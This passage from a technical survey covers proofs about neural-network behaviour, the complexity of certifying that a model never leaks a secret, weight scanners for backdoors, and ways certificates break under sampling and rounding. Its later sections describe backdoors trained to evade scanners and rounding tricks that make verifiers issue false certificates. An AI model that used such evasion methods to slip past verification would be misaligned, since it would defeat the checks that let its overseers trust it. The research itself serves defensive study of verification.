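### Clock arithmetic and shuffles

Models with MLP layers need a different kind of explanation, because a non-linear layer has no matrix product to simplify. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Its attention gives each of the two numbers a fixed weight of one half, so an MLP layer of 512 neurons has to do the addition.

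Earlier research found that such a model places each number $a$ on a circle, at angle $ka$, for a few different values of $k$. Averaging the points for $a$ and $b$ gives a point in the direction $k(a+b)/2$ or directly opposite. The MLP layer has to double this angle. The model can then score each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right sum.

Yip and colleagues found out how the layer does the doubling. Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle, and its effect on the logits follows a wave shifted by twice that angle. Adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve:

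$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big)\,\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in this approximation. Its angle determines where to measure the curve's height, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

This explanation gives a quick bound on the error. Once a linear part, which is easy to compute exactly, is set aside, the slope of the curve is never more than 2. At a distance $x$ from a neuron's angle, the curve therefore differs from the top of the rectangle by at most $2x$. Adding these errors takes one pass over the neurons and gives a single bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. For the four values of $k$ in the main model, the proven bound was 48% to 70% of the curve's typical area, while the measured error was 3% to 5%.

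The result doesn't bound the model's accuracy. It handles each $k$ separately and assumes each neuron responds to only one $k$, but Yip and colleagues found that the neurons' weaker responses at twice the main frequency also matter. When the points for $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to zero, so the main signal is weak, and these weaker responses help compensate.

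Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained bounds on accuracy for networks with one hidden layer. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must name the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

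Their verifier is a program that receives the weights and a proposed explanation of what each neuron does. It works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute how far the right answer leads in the idealized network. The explanation makes this network symmetric, so the lead is the same for every input and a single run is enough.
3. For each input, bound how much the logits of the real network can differ from those of the idealized one.
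4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. On these, the real network must be right.

The verifier's guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though the guarantee will then usually be weak, because the idealized network will be far from the real one. An analyst or an AI system could therefore propose explanations without anyone having to trust them, just as nobody has to trust a solver if a simple checker verifies its output.

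Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their verifier, based on a new explanation of how the networks work, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. An earlier explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any network, even though its description of individual neurons was largely correct. In many of the networks where the new explanation failed, the researchers found that the neurons deviated from it.

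For one of the networks they show, the guarantee is 100%, which proves that the network never gives a wrong result, apart from rounding. A proof built on a mechanism can therefore rule out a behavior entirely when the explanation fits closely enough. Trying all 14,400 inputs would have given the same guarantee in about two seconds, so the result matters mainly as a test of the method.

### Proofs from a learned list of features

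People had to write each of these proofs by hand for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a recipe that could apply to any model. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The proof replaces the activations in each layer with the crosscoder's version of them and keeps track of the error. If $\varepsilon_l$ bounds the error after layer $l$ and $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, then

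$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $t_l$ bounds the new error made at that layer.

Each layer multiplies the error from earlier layers by a factor $K_l$, as in other bounds that multiply Lipschitz constants. If $K_l = 2$ and each of twelve layers adds a new error of 0.01, the final bound is about 41. The researchers report that current crosscoders can't give a useful bound for a whole model, although the bounds within a single MLP layer are informative.

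Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because neurons are non-linear. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only about 30% of the total input from features. The researchers retrained the crosscoder with a penalty on everything but the strongest feature. This raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% larger reconstruction error. That should make future proofs easier, though it reduces only one source of error.

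Even a successful proof of this kind would only bound the model's average loss on a particular dataset. It would be a shorter way to establish how the model performs on those texts, but it wouldn't rule out a forbidden output on others.

### Circuits that provably match the network

Another option is to prove something about a part of a larger model, or about a small region of its inputs. Hadad and colleagues did this for circuits in image classifiers. They compared two ways of finding circuits. Both start from the whole network and remove one component after another as long as the outputs still match, but one checks the match on sample images and the other proves it for a small region around each image. The table gives the share of the sample-based circuits that kept matching throughout the region, and the average time per circuit:

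| Images | Sample-based circuits that held up | Sample-based search | Search with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with proofs held up, by construction, and were only slightly larger. The traffic-sign circuits, for example, averaged 29.6 components instead of 28.9.

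Hadad and colleagues proved a second property, closer to a claim about pathways. They keep the image fixed and let all the components outside the circuit take any values they could take on nearby images. If the output stays within a tolerance $\delta$, those components provably have little influence on it for that image and that range of values. Only 33–63% of the circuits found by the usual methods, which freeze the other components at zero or at their average, had this property.

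Certifying a circuit doesn't show that it is the network's only way of performing a behavior. A toy network in the same paper has two yes-or-no inputs and must output the second. One component computes the answer alone, but two others can also compute it together. Removing the first circuit would leave the second in place.

### Readable stand-ins for layers of GPT-2

Researchers often interpret a large language model by training a more readable network to stand in for part of it, then studying that network instead of the model's own neurons. Two such networks are the sparse autoencoder, which here reconstructs the residual stream, and the transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer. A conclusion about the stand-in applies to the model only if the two agree.

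Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, first tested how stable the features are when the wording changes. In their example, the strongest features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen describe pathogens, but after a small change of wording they describe workplace culture. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after to 0.37 (about 11 shared features), averaged over the layers. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13 (about 5 shared features). GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable under synonyms, with an overlap of 0.79.

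These tests can't show how bad the worst case is, so Ladner and Althoff also used a solver. They defined a region of stream vectors at one layer and proved that, for every vector in it, no entry of the stand-in's output differs from the correct value by more than some $\delta$. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, they proved a $\delta$ below 1. This isn't negligible, as swapping synonyms changed entries of the model's own stream by similar amounts. The proven bounds were larger in later layers, and so were the largest differences they found by attack, so the stand-ins really are less accurate there.

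Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to suit the proof lowered the proven bound by about 90%. But only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word replacements. That is plausible, but the solver's bounds are also loose, so more features may stay among the strongest than the proof can show.

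As with circuits, a small $\delta$ would let someone extend a proof about the stand-in to the real layer. The list of features could still be incomplete, though. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in may have no feature for something unsafe, in which case people reading the stand-in would see no sign of it.

### How much the guardrail certificates prove

The largest model in any of these studies is Llama-3.1-8B, which Kezins and colleagues turned into a guardrail classifier for toxic text. They avoid the difficulty of analyzing 8 billion parameters by checking only the last step. There, the classifier computes a weighted sum $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ of the final vector's entries, turns it into a score between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. If each entry $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest possible sum is

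$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b.$$

If the weights are 2 and −1, there is no constant term, the first entry is between 1 and 3, and the second is between 0 and 4, then the minimum of the weighted sum is $2 - 4 = -2$, which takes almost no time to calculate.

None of the boxes passed. Each single large box contains all the examples used to build it, and some of those scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80, so any region containing them would fail. Running the classifier on the texts was enough to reveal this, so the proof adds little here. A proof for a box that passed would have been valuable, but it would have covered only final vectors inside that box, and nothing in the method proves that a new toxic text produces such a vector.

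Kezins and colleagues also give probabilistic certificates. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to the vectors of the toxic examples and calculate how likely a vector drawn from the mixture is to score above the threshold. At the ordinary threshold, the probability was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised it to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but the BERT classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

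These percentages are exact for the fitted mixture, but they aren't bounds on how often the classifiers catch real toxic texts. At the ordinary threshold, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic test texts and BERT caught 86. If Llama caught only 80% of such texts, the chance of it catching 100 in a row would be about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so either the mixture fits poorly or the test texts are unusual. The method also can't prove that a classifier never misses a toxic text, because a normal distribution has no lower limit and always puts some probability below the threshold. BERT's 100% is therefore rounded.

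### From parts to a whole model

The proofs that need no data cover every input, but only for very small models. The proofs about larger models start from chosen examples:

| Work | What the result is about | Inputs covered | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Accuracy of a one-layer transformer | All lists | None |
| Yip and colleagues | Error in one MLP layer's main mechanism | All pairs of numbers | None |
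| Wu and colleagues | Accuracy of a network with one hidden layer | All pairs of shuffles | None |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Loss of a small language model (no useful bound yet) | The texts in a dataset | Dataset and trained crosscoder |
| Hadad and colleagues | Match between a circuit and an image classifier | Small regions around chosen images | The chosen images |
| Ladner and Althoff | Match between a stand-in and one layer of GPT-2 | Vectors in a region around sampled activations | Sentences, synonyms and a trained stand-in |
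| Kezins and colleagues, boxes | Last step of a classifier | Final vectors in a box | 10,000 toxic texts |
| Kezins and colleagues, mixtures | Probability for the last step | None with certainty | 10,000 toxic texts |

Researchers ran the small models many times to discover their mechanisms, but the proofs' guarantees don't depend on those observations.

Proofs for the larger models also use data, because bounds on a whole set of inputs become useless after many layers. Ladner and Althoff therefore build the region at each layer from activations they recorded there. The proof is sound for that region, but nobody has proved that every version of the sentence made by swapping in synonyms stays inside it.

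They propose to close this gap one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP layer after it. The first region would contain the embeddings of all the synonym versions. For each block, a solver would then prove that every vector in the block's region leads to a vector in the next block's region. If this worked for every block, the regions would provably contain everything those sentences can produce, and the results for the separate layers would hold for the whole model.

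The regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them loosens the bounds at each layer, so later layers need larger regions. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computation on each block or retraining the model so that its blocks are easier to bound. Even a complete chain would cover only one sentence and the versions of it made by swapping in synonyms.

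## Is there a general method, and can a weight scanner stand in for a proof?

Each proof about transformers so far covers only a very small model or a small region of inputs. Better methods will probably extend these proofs. But complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives strong reasons to think that no fast method can settle every case.

### One leaking prompt or every prompt

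If a model has learned a secret, a single prompt that reveals it proves that the model can leak it, and anyone can check this by running the prompt. A proof that the model never leaks the secret has to cover every allowed prompt. A failed search doesn't prove this because it may have missed a leak, as limited searches did in Feng and Stiller's experiments with secrets planted in real models.

Complexity theory describes this asymmetry with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Does some prompt leak the secret?" is in NP, because the leaking prompt is the proof. A question is in co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. "Does the model keep the secret on every prompt?" is in co-NP, because a leaking prompt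 proves that the answer is no. There may be no short proof that the answer is yes.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete verifier." In September 2026, Feng and Stiller proved that deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete, and that certifying there is none is co-NP-complete if decoding is deterministic. Their theorems cover any model and judge that run in polynomial time, with limits on prompt and output length.

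A fast algorithm that could certify or refute every such model could also solve every problem in NP quickly. That would mean P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. The theorem also implies that no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every safe model unless NP = co-NP, which most experts also doubt. Some safe models would have no short proof of safety in that system, even if someone had unlimited time to look for one.

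### A logic puzzle inside a model

The proof starts from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

Feng and Stiller show how to build a model that solves the puzzle when someone prompts it. The prompt is a string of zeros and ones, one for each variable. For each clause, a threshold unit checks whether it is true. If 1 stands for true, the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" is true exactly when

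$$a + b + (1-c) \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a + b - c \ge 0.$$

One more unit checks whether all the clause units are on. If they are, the model prints the secret. Otherwise, it prints a harmless string.

A prompt leaks the secret exactly when it solves the puzzle, so certifying the model means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast general method for certifying models would therefore also quickly determine whether these puzzles have solutions. Each extra variable doubles the number of prompts to consider. The part of the model that evaluates the formula has only two layers of units, so the difficulty does not come from depth.

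### Random sampling makes it harder

Most language models sample their outputs, so a realistic requirement might be that no prompt makes the model leak the secret with a probability above 1%. One leaking run does little to refute a claim that the model meets this requirement, because the probability of a leak from that prompt could still be far below 1%. Refuting the claim requires showing that more than 1% of the possible random choices lead to a leak from the same prompt.

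Deciding this exactly is hard even for a single given prompt. The problem is complete for PP, a class that covers questions about whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property. Certification has to settle such a question for every prompt. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is complete for $\text{co-NP}^{\text{PP}}$ for any fixed rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Roughly, certification would still be as hard as a co-NP problem for a computer that could answer counting questions in a single step.

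Certification is easier, and back in co-NP, if the model makes only one random choice, at the very end, from a table of probabilities that it computes quickly. The leak probability for a prompt is then easy to compute. Ordinary text generation doesn't work like this, because each sampled token influences the next ones. Certification is also easier if we know in advance that no worst-case leak probability is close to the threshold, because repeated sampling can then check whether a given prompt's leak probability exceeds it, with a small chance of error.

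Finding a safe modification of a model is even harder. Feng and Stiller ask whether some change up to a given size can keep a list of good answers and remove every leak. Checking even one proposed change requires certifying the modified model.

### Attention that can be certified quickly

These results concern models in general, and restricting the architecture can make certification much easier. Feng and Stiller study attention models that choose between two output tokens according to the sign of a logit difference. With a single attention head, deterministic decoding and a fixed last token, this difference has the form

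$$f = \beta + \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend only on the token at position $i$. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the sign. The sign of $f$ is therefore that of $\sum_i (a_i + \beta b_i)$, in which every position contributes separately. If the tokens can vary freely, the worst prompt simply has the worst token at each position. Gross and colleagues used the same trick in their proofs about the model that picks the largest number.

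The method still works if the model first has some local layers, in which each token can attend only to itself and a few tokens before it. With $m$ local layers and windows of $w$ tokens, each position's contribution depends on at most

$$R = 1 + m(w-1)$$

tokens. The algorithm goes through all possible windows of $R$ tokens and makes sure that overlapping windows agree. For a fixed vocabulary, it runs in polynomial time as long as $R$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt length.

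That can still be far too slow. Two local layers with windows of three tokens give $R = 5$. With a vocabulary of two tokens there are 32 possible five-token windows, but with 50,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$. The theorem also doesn't allow an MLP layer or normalization after the global head, and it assumes exact arithmetic there.

A second head in the global layer adds a second fraction with a different denominator, so the trick no longer separates the positions. Exact certification is then co-NP-complete, but the known hard cases have extremely small logit differences. For a fixed number of heads, a polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish models whose logit difference exceeds a reasonable margin from models whose logit difference stays below zero by the same margin.

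Two global layers make certification co-NP-complete even with one head per layer, no MLP layers, no normalization and a reasonable margin. The proof uses another standard hard problem, deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be divided into two groups with at least a given number of edges between them. The prompt assigns each node to a group. The first layer computes two summaries for every possible edge, and the second combines them and compares the total with the required number. GPT-2 Small has twelve global layers with twelve heads each, so the fast algorithm doesn't cover it.

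### Rice's theorem and finite models

A stronger claim is that certification is impossible, however much time one has. Agarwal (2026) argues for this in *No Certificate for Alignment* using Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. No algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

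No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the word *detonate*. For any program, we can build a new one that runs it with its output hidden and then prints *detonate*. The new program prints the word if and only if the original finishes, so an algorithm that could always detect the printing could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

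Some idealized transformers can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them. As Agarwal concedes, it doesn't apply to a fixed model with a limited context window and finite precision. Such a model has finitely many possible prompts, and if decoding is deterministic, each run either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. Running every prompt would therefore settle the question, but there are far too many to run in a practical amount of time. Rice's theorem thus adds nothing to the co-NP result for these models.

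### The trilemma

Agarwal also argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time) at once, though it can have any two of these properties. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bound propagation is sound and fast but leaves some true properties unproved. A program that labels every model "safe" is fast and complete but unsound.

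Katz and colleagues, who created Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP.

Agarwal separately argues that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete, because it can test only a limited number of inputs. The example is a model with one weight, $\theta$, that outputs 1 for inputs above $\theta$ and 0 for the rest. The model counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Models with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tests no input in that range cannot distinguish them.

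This is a good argument about testing, but it doesn't apply to proofs from weights, because a verifier with access to the weights can look up $\theta$. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if P = NP, but that is true only for verifiers that do nothing except run the model. For a verifier that analyzes the weights, the trilemma depends entirely on the NP-completeness result.

Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. Interval propagation proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square but not for larger ones, and for the whole square it proved only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the theory predicts, but it comes from using a weak method on an easy problem. A single layer of 32 ReLUs divides a plane into at most 529 pieces,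 and the network is linear on each, so a complete check needs at most 529 small calculations.

If P ≠ NP, any verifier that is both sound and fast must leave some true properties unproved. One-sided certificates have this limitation by design. When the test fails on a safe model, the developer loses time or has to use a different model, whereas an unsound test could pass a dangerous one. A developer can also retrain or redesign a model until the test succeeds, so a certificate doesn't have to work for every model to be useful.

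### Hard in general, sometimes easy in particular

Worst-case results apply to the hardest networks in a class and reveal little about any particular trained network. Feng and Stiller's proof, for example, uses models built to contain logic puzzles. The theorems don't determine whether ordinary training produces networks that are much easier to certify. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries in the 2026 verification competition, although the general problem is NP-complete.

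Some recent evidence comes from weight-space programming, in which an AI system analyzes and edits the weights of other networks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could write and run analysis programs, but it could not train anything and could run each network at most 50 times. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights and the task description fully determined the answer.

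In one set of problems, each network had about 20 units and contained six counters. Astra had to find how many steps each output takes to repeat, a number that could exceed $10^{13}$. It worked out each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. It solved all 20 problems without running any of the networks.

In another task, Astra had to merge parts of two photo classifiers, each with a layer of 128 ReLUs. It noticed that the features entering these layers are never negative. About 110 of the 128 units also had no negative weights and no negative bias, so their inputs can't be negative and their ReLUs never cut anything off. This proves that those units behave linearly on every possible photograph. (The researchers had trained some units to have non-negative weights, so such a simple proof may not exist in an ordinary classifier.)

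These results show that some problems in the hard class are easy, but the networks were small and the researchers had used a program to write many of them. Astra was much less reliable where no proof was available. It solved all 15 verification problems that depended on the weights alone, but only 32 of 57 that depended on real data it couldn't see. In the hardest versions, it had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy, and it succeeded in only 2 of 27 cases.

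### Scanners that learn from known bad models

A weight scanner estimates whether a model's weights look like those of known bad models, which takes far less computation than a proof. The largest test of such scanners was TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors, begun in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several scanner designs.

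The basic approach is to collect many clean and many backdoored models, turn each one into a list of features, and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. One team computed statistics for each layer, such as mean, spread, matrix norms and largest singular values. Another team took the raw weights, subtracted a reference model's weights, and trained a linear classifier on the 1,000 most informative ones.

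A backdoor can leave visible traces in the weights. If a trigger has to turn any image into a "stop sign", the final layer must map a much wider range of features to that label than to the others, so the weights leading to that label tend to have an unusually large sum.

The table shows AUC, the probability that the scanner scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. A perfect scanner has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

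| Models (competition round) | Layer statistics | Linear classifier on raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection (10) | – | 0.96 |
| Image recognition (11) | – | 0.99 |
| Malware detection (12) | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection (13) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Game-like control tasks (14) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (15) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Game-like control tasks (16) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Malware detection (17) | 0.99 | – |
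| Malware detection (18) | 0.72 | – |

Some of these scores are excellent, but a method that was nearly perfect in one round could be little better than guessing in another. The linear classifier scored 0.96 on one set of object detectors and 0.52 on the next. The scanners also need labeled models similar to the one being inspected, which are hard to provide for a large language model.

Even differences that don't affect a model's outputs can make a scanner less accurate. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights to new positions without changing any output. The linear classifier had an AUC of 0.54 on one group of small image classifiers trained from different random starting points. Sorting the weights in each matrix by size before comparing them raised the AUC to 0.87.

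Reese and colleagues report that detection became less accurate as models grew, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. They also found that clean models often have natural vulnerabilities that behave like backdoors and cause false alarms. Pham and Sun found similar triggers in a clean network when they tried to verify that it had none. Alarms are also hard to confirm because a weight scanner doesn't identify the trigger.

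A newer method can identify part of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scores every token in the vocabulary from the weights of a fine-tuned language model, without using any data or running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase. The overall ranking failed in all eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it, although the trigger still ranked first at some single place in each network.

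### Language models as scanners

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to detect backdoors without training on examples of them. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. One question was whether a single pathway through the attention layer dominates. The transformers used for training had harmless abnormalities, such as dead neurons or enlarged weights. To scan a new model, they combined the answers to 13 questions into one score.

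They compared this oracle with a score computed from the attention weights, on four kinds of backdoor:

| Backdoor | AUC, attention-weight score | AUC, oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger is the first token | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to look normal on such scores | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger is the last token | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger is the first token, weakly trained | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The fixed score worked best on the backdoors that suited it and failed on the others, while the oracle was more consistent. In a separate test with only ordinary first-token triggers, the oracle flagged 94% of the backdoored models but also 20% of the clean ones. Its worst miss was a model whose backdoor had barely changed the weights. That model scored −56.5, slightly more reassuring than the −55.5 of a typical clean model.

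General-purpose language models can also do some of this without special training. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's review, along with the four rules the networks should follow. The model couldn't run code. It found the flaw in all 15 networks where the researchers had hidden a rule or shifted a threshold, but in only one of three with a hidden trigger. It wrongly reported that one of the other two followed the rules.

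It had even more trouble confirming that a network was fine. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two on its own and tentatively cleared a third only after the researchers demanded an answer. It wrongly flagged the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. In four pilot networks, it found the planted flaw but missed another that the researchers had introduced by accident.

Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that the method "cannot yet certify that a network is correct". They also say that other tools would work better on these networks. Running the main test's 21 networks on about 400,000 requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. A complete verifier could probably prove that a network with 433 parameters follows the rules.

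Other studies suggest that language models are not ready to judge what a network cannot do. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that leading models could identify what small networks do but could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) concludes that the model it tested, which had no tools, combined local arithmetic with prior guesses and did not trace how the weights work together. Larger networks are even harder to judge. Nusrat and Nusrat report that GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model had been trained to agree with its user.

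### What a clean scan is worth

A scanner with known error rates does provide evidence. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 94% of those and flags 20% of clean models, as Kabra and colleagues' oracle did in its best test. Among 10,000 models, it would catch 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and miss 6. It would flag 1,980 clean models and pass 7,920. A model that passes would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 100 before the scan. Most alarms would be false, since only 94 of the 2,074 flagged models would have a backdoor.

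This calculation assumes that the backdoors resemble those in the test. An attacker who knows how the scanner works can train a model to pass it, as with Khilar's penalized models, and then the 94% no longer applies. A sound certificate doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves. If Pham and Sun's method proves that no 3 × 3 patch works on a given set of images, that is true whether or not someone tried to plant a backdoor.

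Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are computationally undetectable, meaning that no efficient scanner can reliably distinguish models that contain them from clean ones. A sound proof method never certifies a backdoored model as clean, so if it is fast and uses only the weights, it must also fail to certify nearly all the clean models that it cannot distinguish from backdoored ones.

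## Does a proved limit survive deployment, fine-tuning and added tools?

A sound certificate holds however clever an attacker is, but only for the system it describes. It assumes specific weights, arithmetic, decoding rule, input format and surrounding software. If one of these changes, the proof is still correct but may no longer apply to the system in use.

### Decoding and input format

Suppose someone has proved that the logit of a forbidden token $t$ is always at least 0.3 below the highest logit. A model that always takes the top token then never picks $t$. If the operator switches to sampling, the model could pick $t$ up to 43% of the time, because a gap of $m$ only limits its probability to $1/(1+e^m)$. Keeping that limit below one in a million requires a gap of about 13.8. Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature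 of 2 doubles the required gap.

Even with the top-token rule, the certificate can fail if the software restricts the choice of tokens. For example, programs that force a model to write valid code block every token that would make the code invalid. If they block the token with the highest logit, $t$ may have the highest logit among those left.

A limit on probability usually applies to a single answer. If each answer leaks a secret with a probability of at most 1%, someone who collects 100 independent answers could have a 63% chance of getting the secret. A deployed model can also receive inputs outside the certified domain without anyone noticing. If the domain contains only prompts that begin with the operator's instructions, a program that drops the oldest text from long conversations will eventually drop those instructions and produce prompts outside the domain.

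### Proofs use real numbers, computers round

Most proofs about networks treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so computing $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, while $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1. In the 64-bit format, both give 1. The result of a sum depends on the precision and the order of addition, and that order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

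Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit rounding errors systematically. They darkened an image until a complete verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its label. They then took the permitted variation that came closest to getting a different label, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors caused the network to misclassify it. The verifier had ruled out any such image. They needed a different image for each implementation of the network, because each rounds differently.

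A certificate with some slack might hold despite floating-point errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that compares a network's margin with its Lipschitz constant. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and Murray and others had already proved its code correct. It still issued false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only for image changes of about two millionths or less. A search found none at the sizes people normally certify.

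The result was worse when Murray assumed that an attacker had supplied the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel and leave the Lipschitz constant unchanged. But 32-bit numbers near a million are one-sixteenth apart, so the real network's rounding errors became large. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

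Szász and colleagues built backdoors triggered by the computing environment. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum like $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, and the result switches the network between normal and wrong answers. With the same weights, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one numerical precision and 0.11% in the other. Another network, run on a graphics processor, worked normally on batches of ten images but failed on single images. They tried ten verifier set-ups, including three versions of β-CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds. All ten detected the backdoor in the batch-sensitive network but missed both the precision trigger and a trigger based on a rarer order of addition, though none of the environments tested set off the latter.

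### What can be done about rounding

One remedy is to prove a bound $E$ on the total rounding error and require a margin above $L\varepsilon + E$ instead of $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to the input. Murray's version rejects all the known false certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of digits that are both correctly classified and certified falls only from 95.4% to 95.2%. For CIFAR-10, it falls from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% if the certifier also uses measurements from a more precise run.

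Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for language models. The standard error bound for a sum becomes useless at 2,048 terms in this format, and GPT-2 Small's MLP layers sum 3,072 terms. Graphics processors often add 16-bit products in 32 bits, which should help, but Murray leaves this case to future work.

Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in a fully deterministic environment and verifying it for exactly the order of operations and precision used there. Another option is quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a small set of values so that it can run on integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers don't overflow. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a sound and complete method for verifying such networks.

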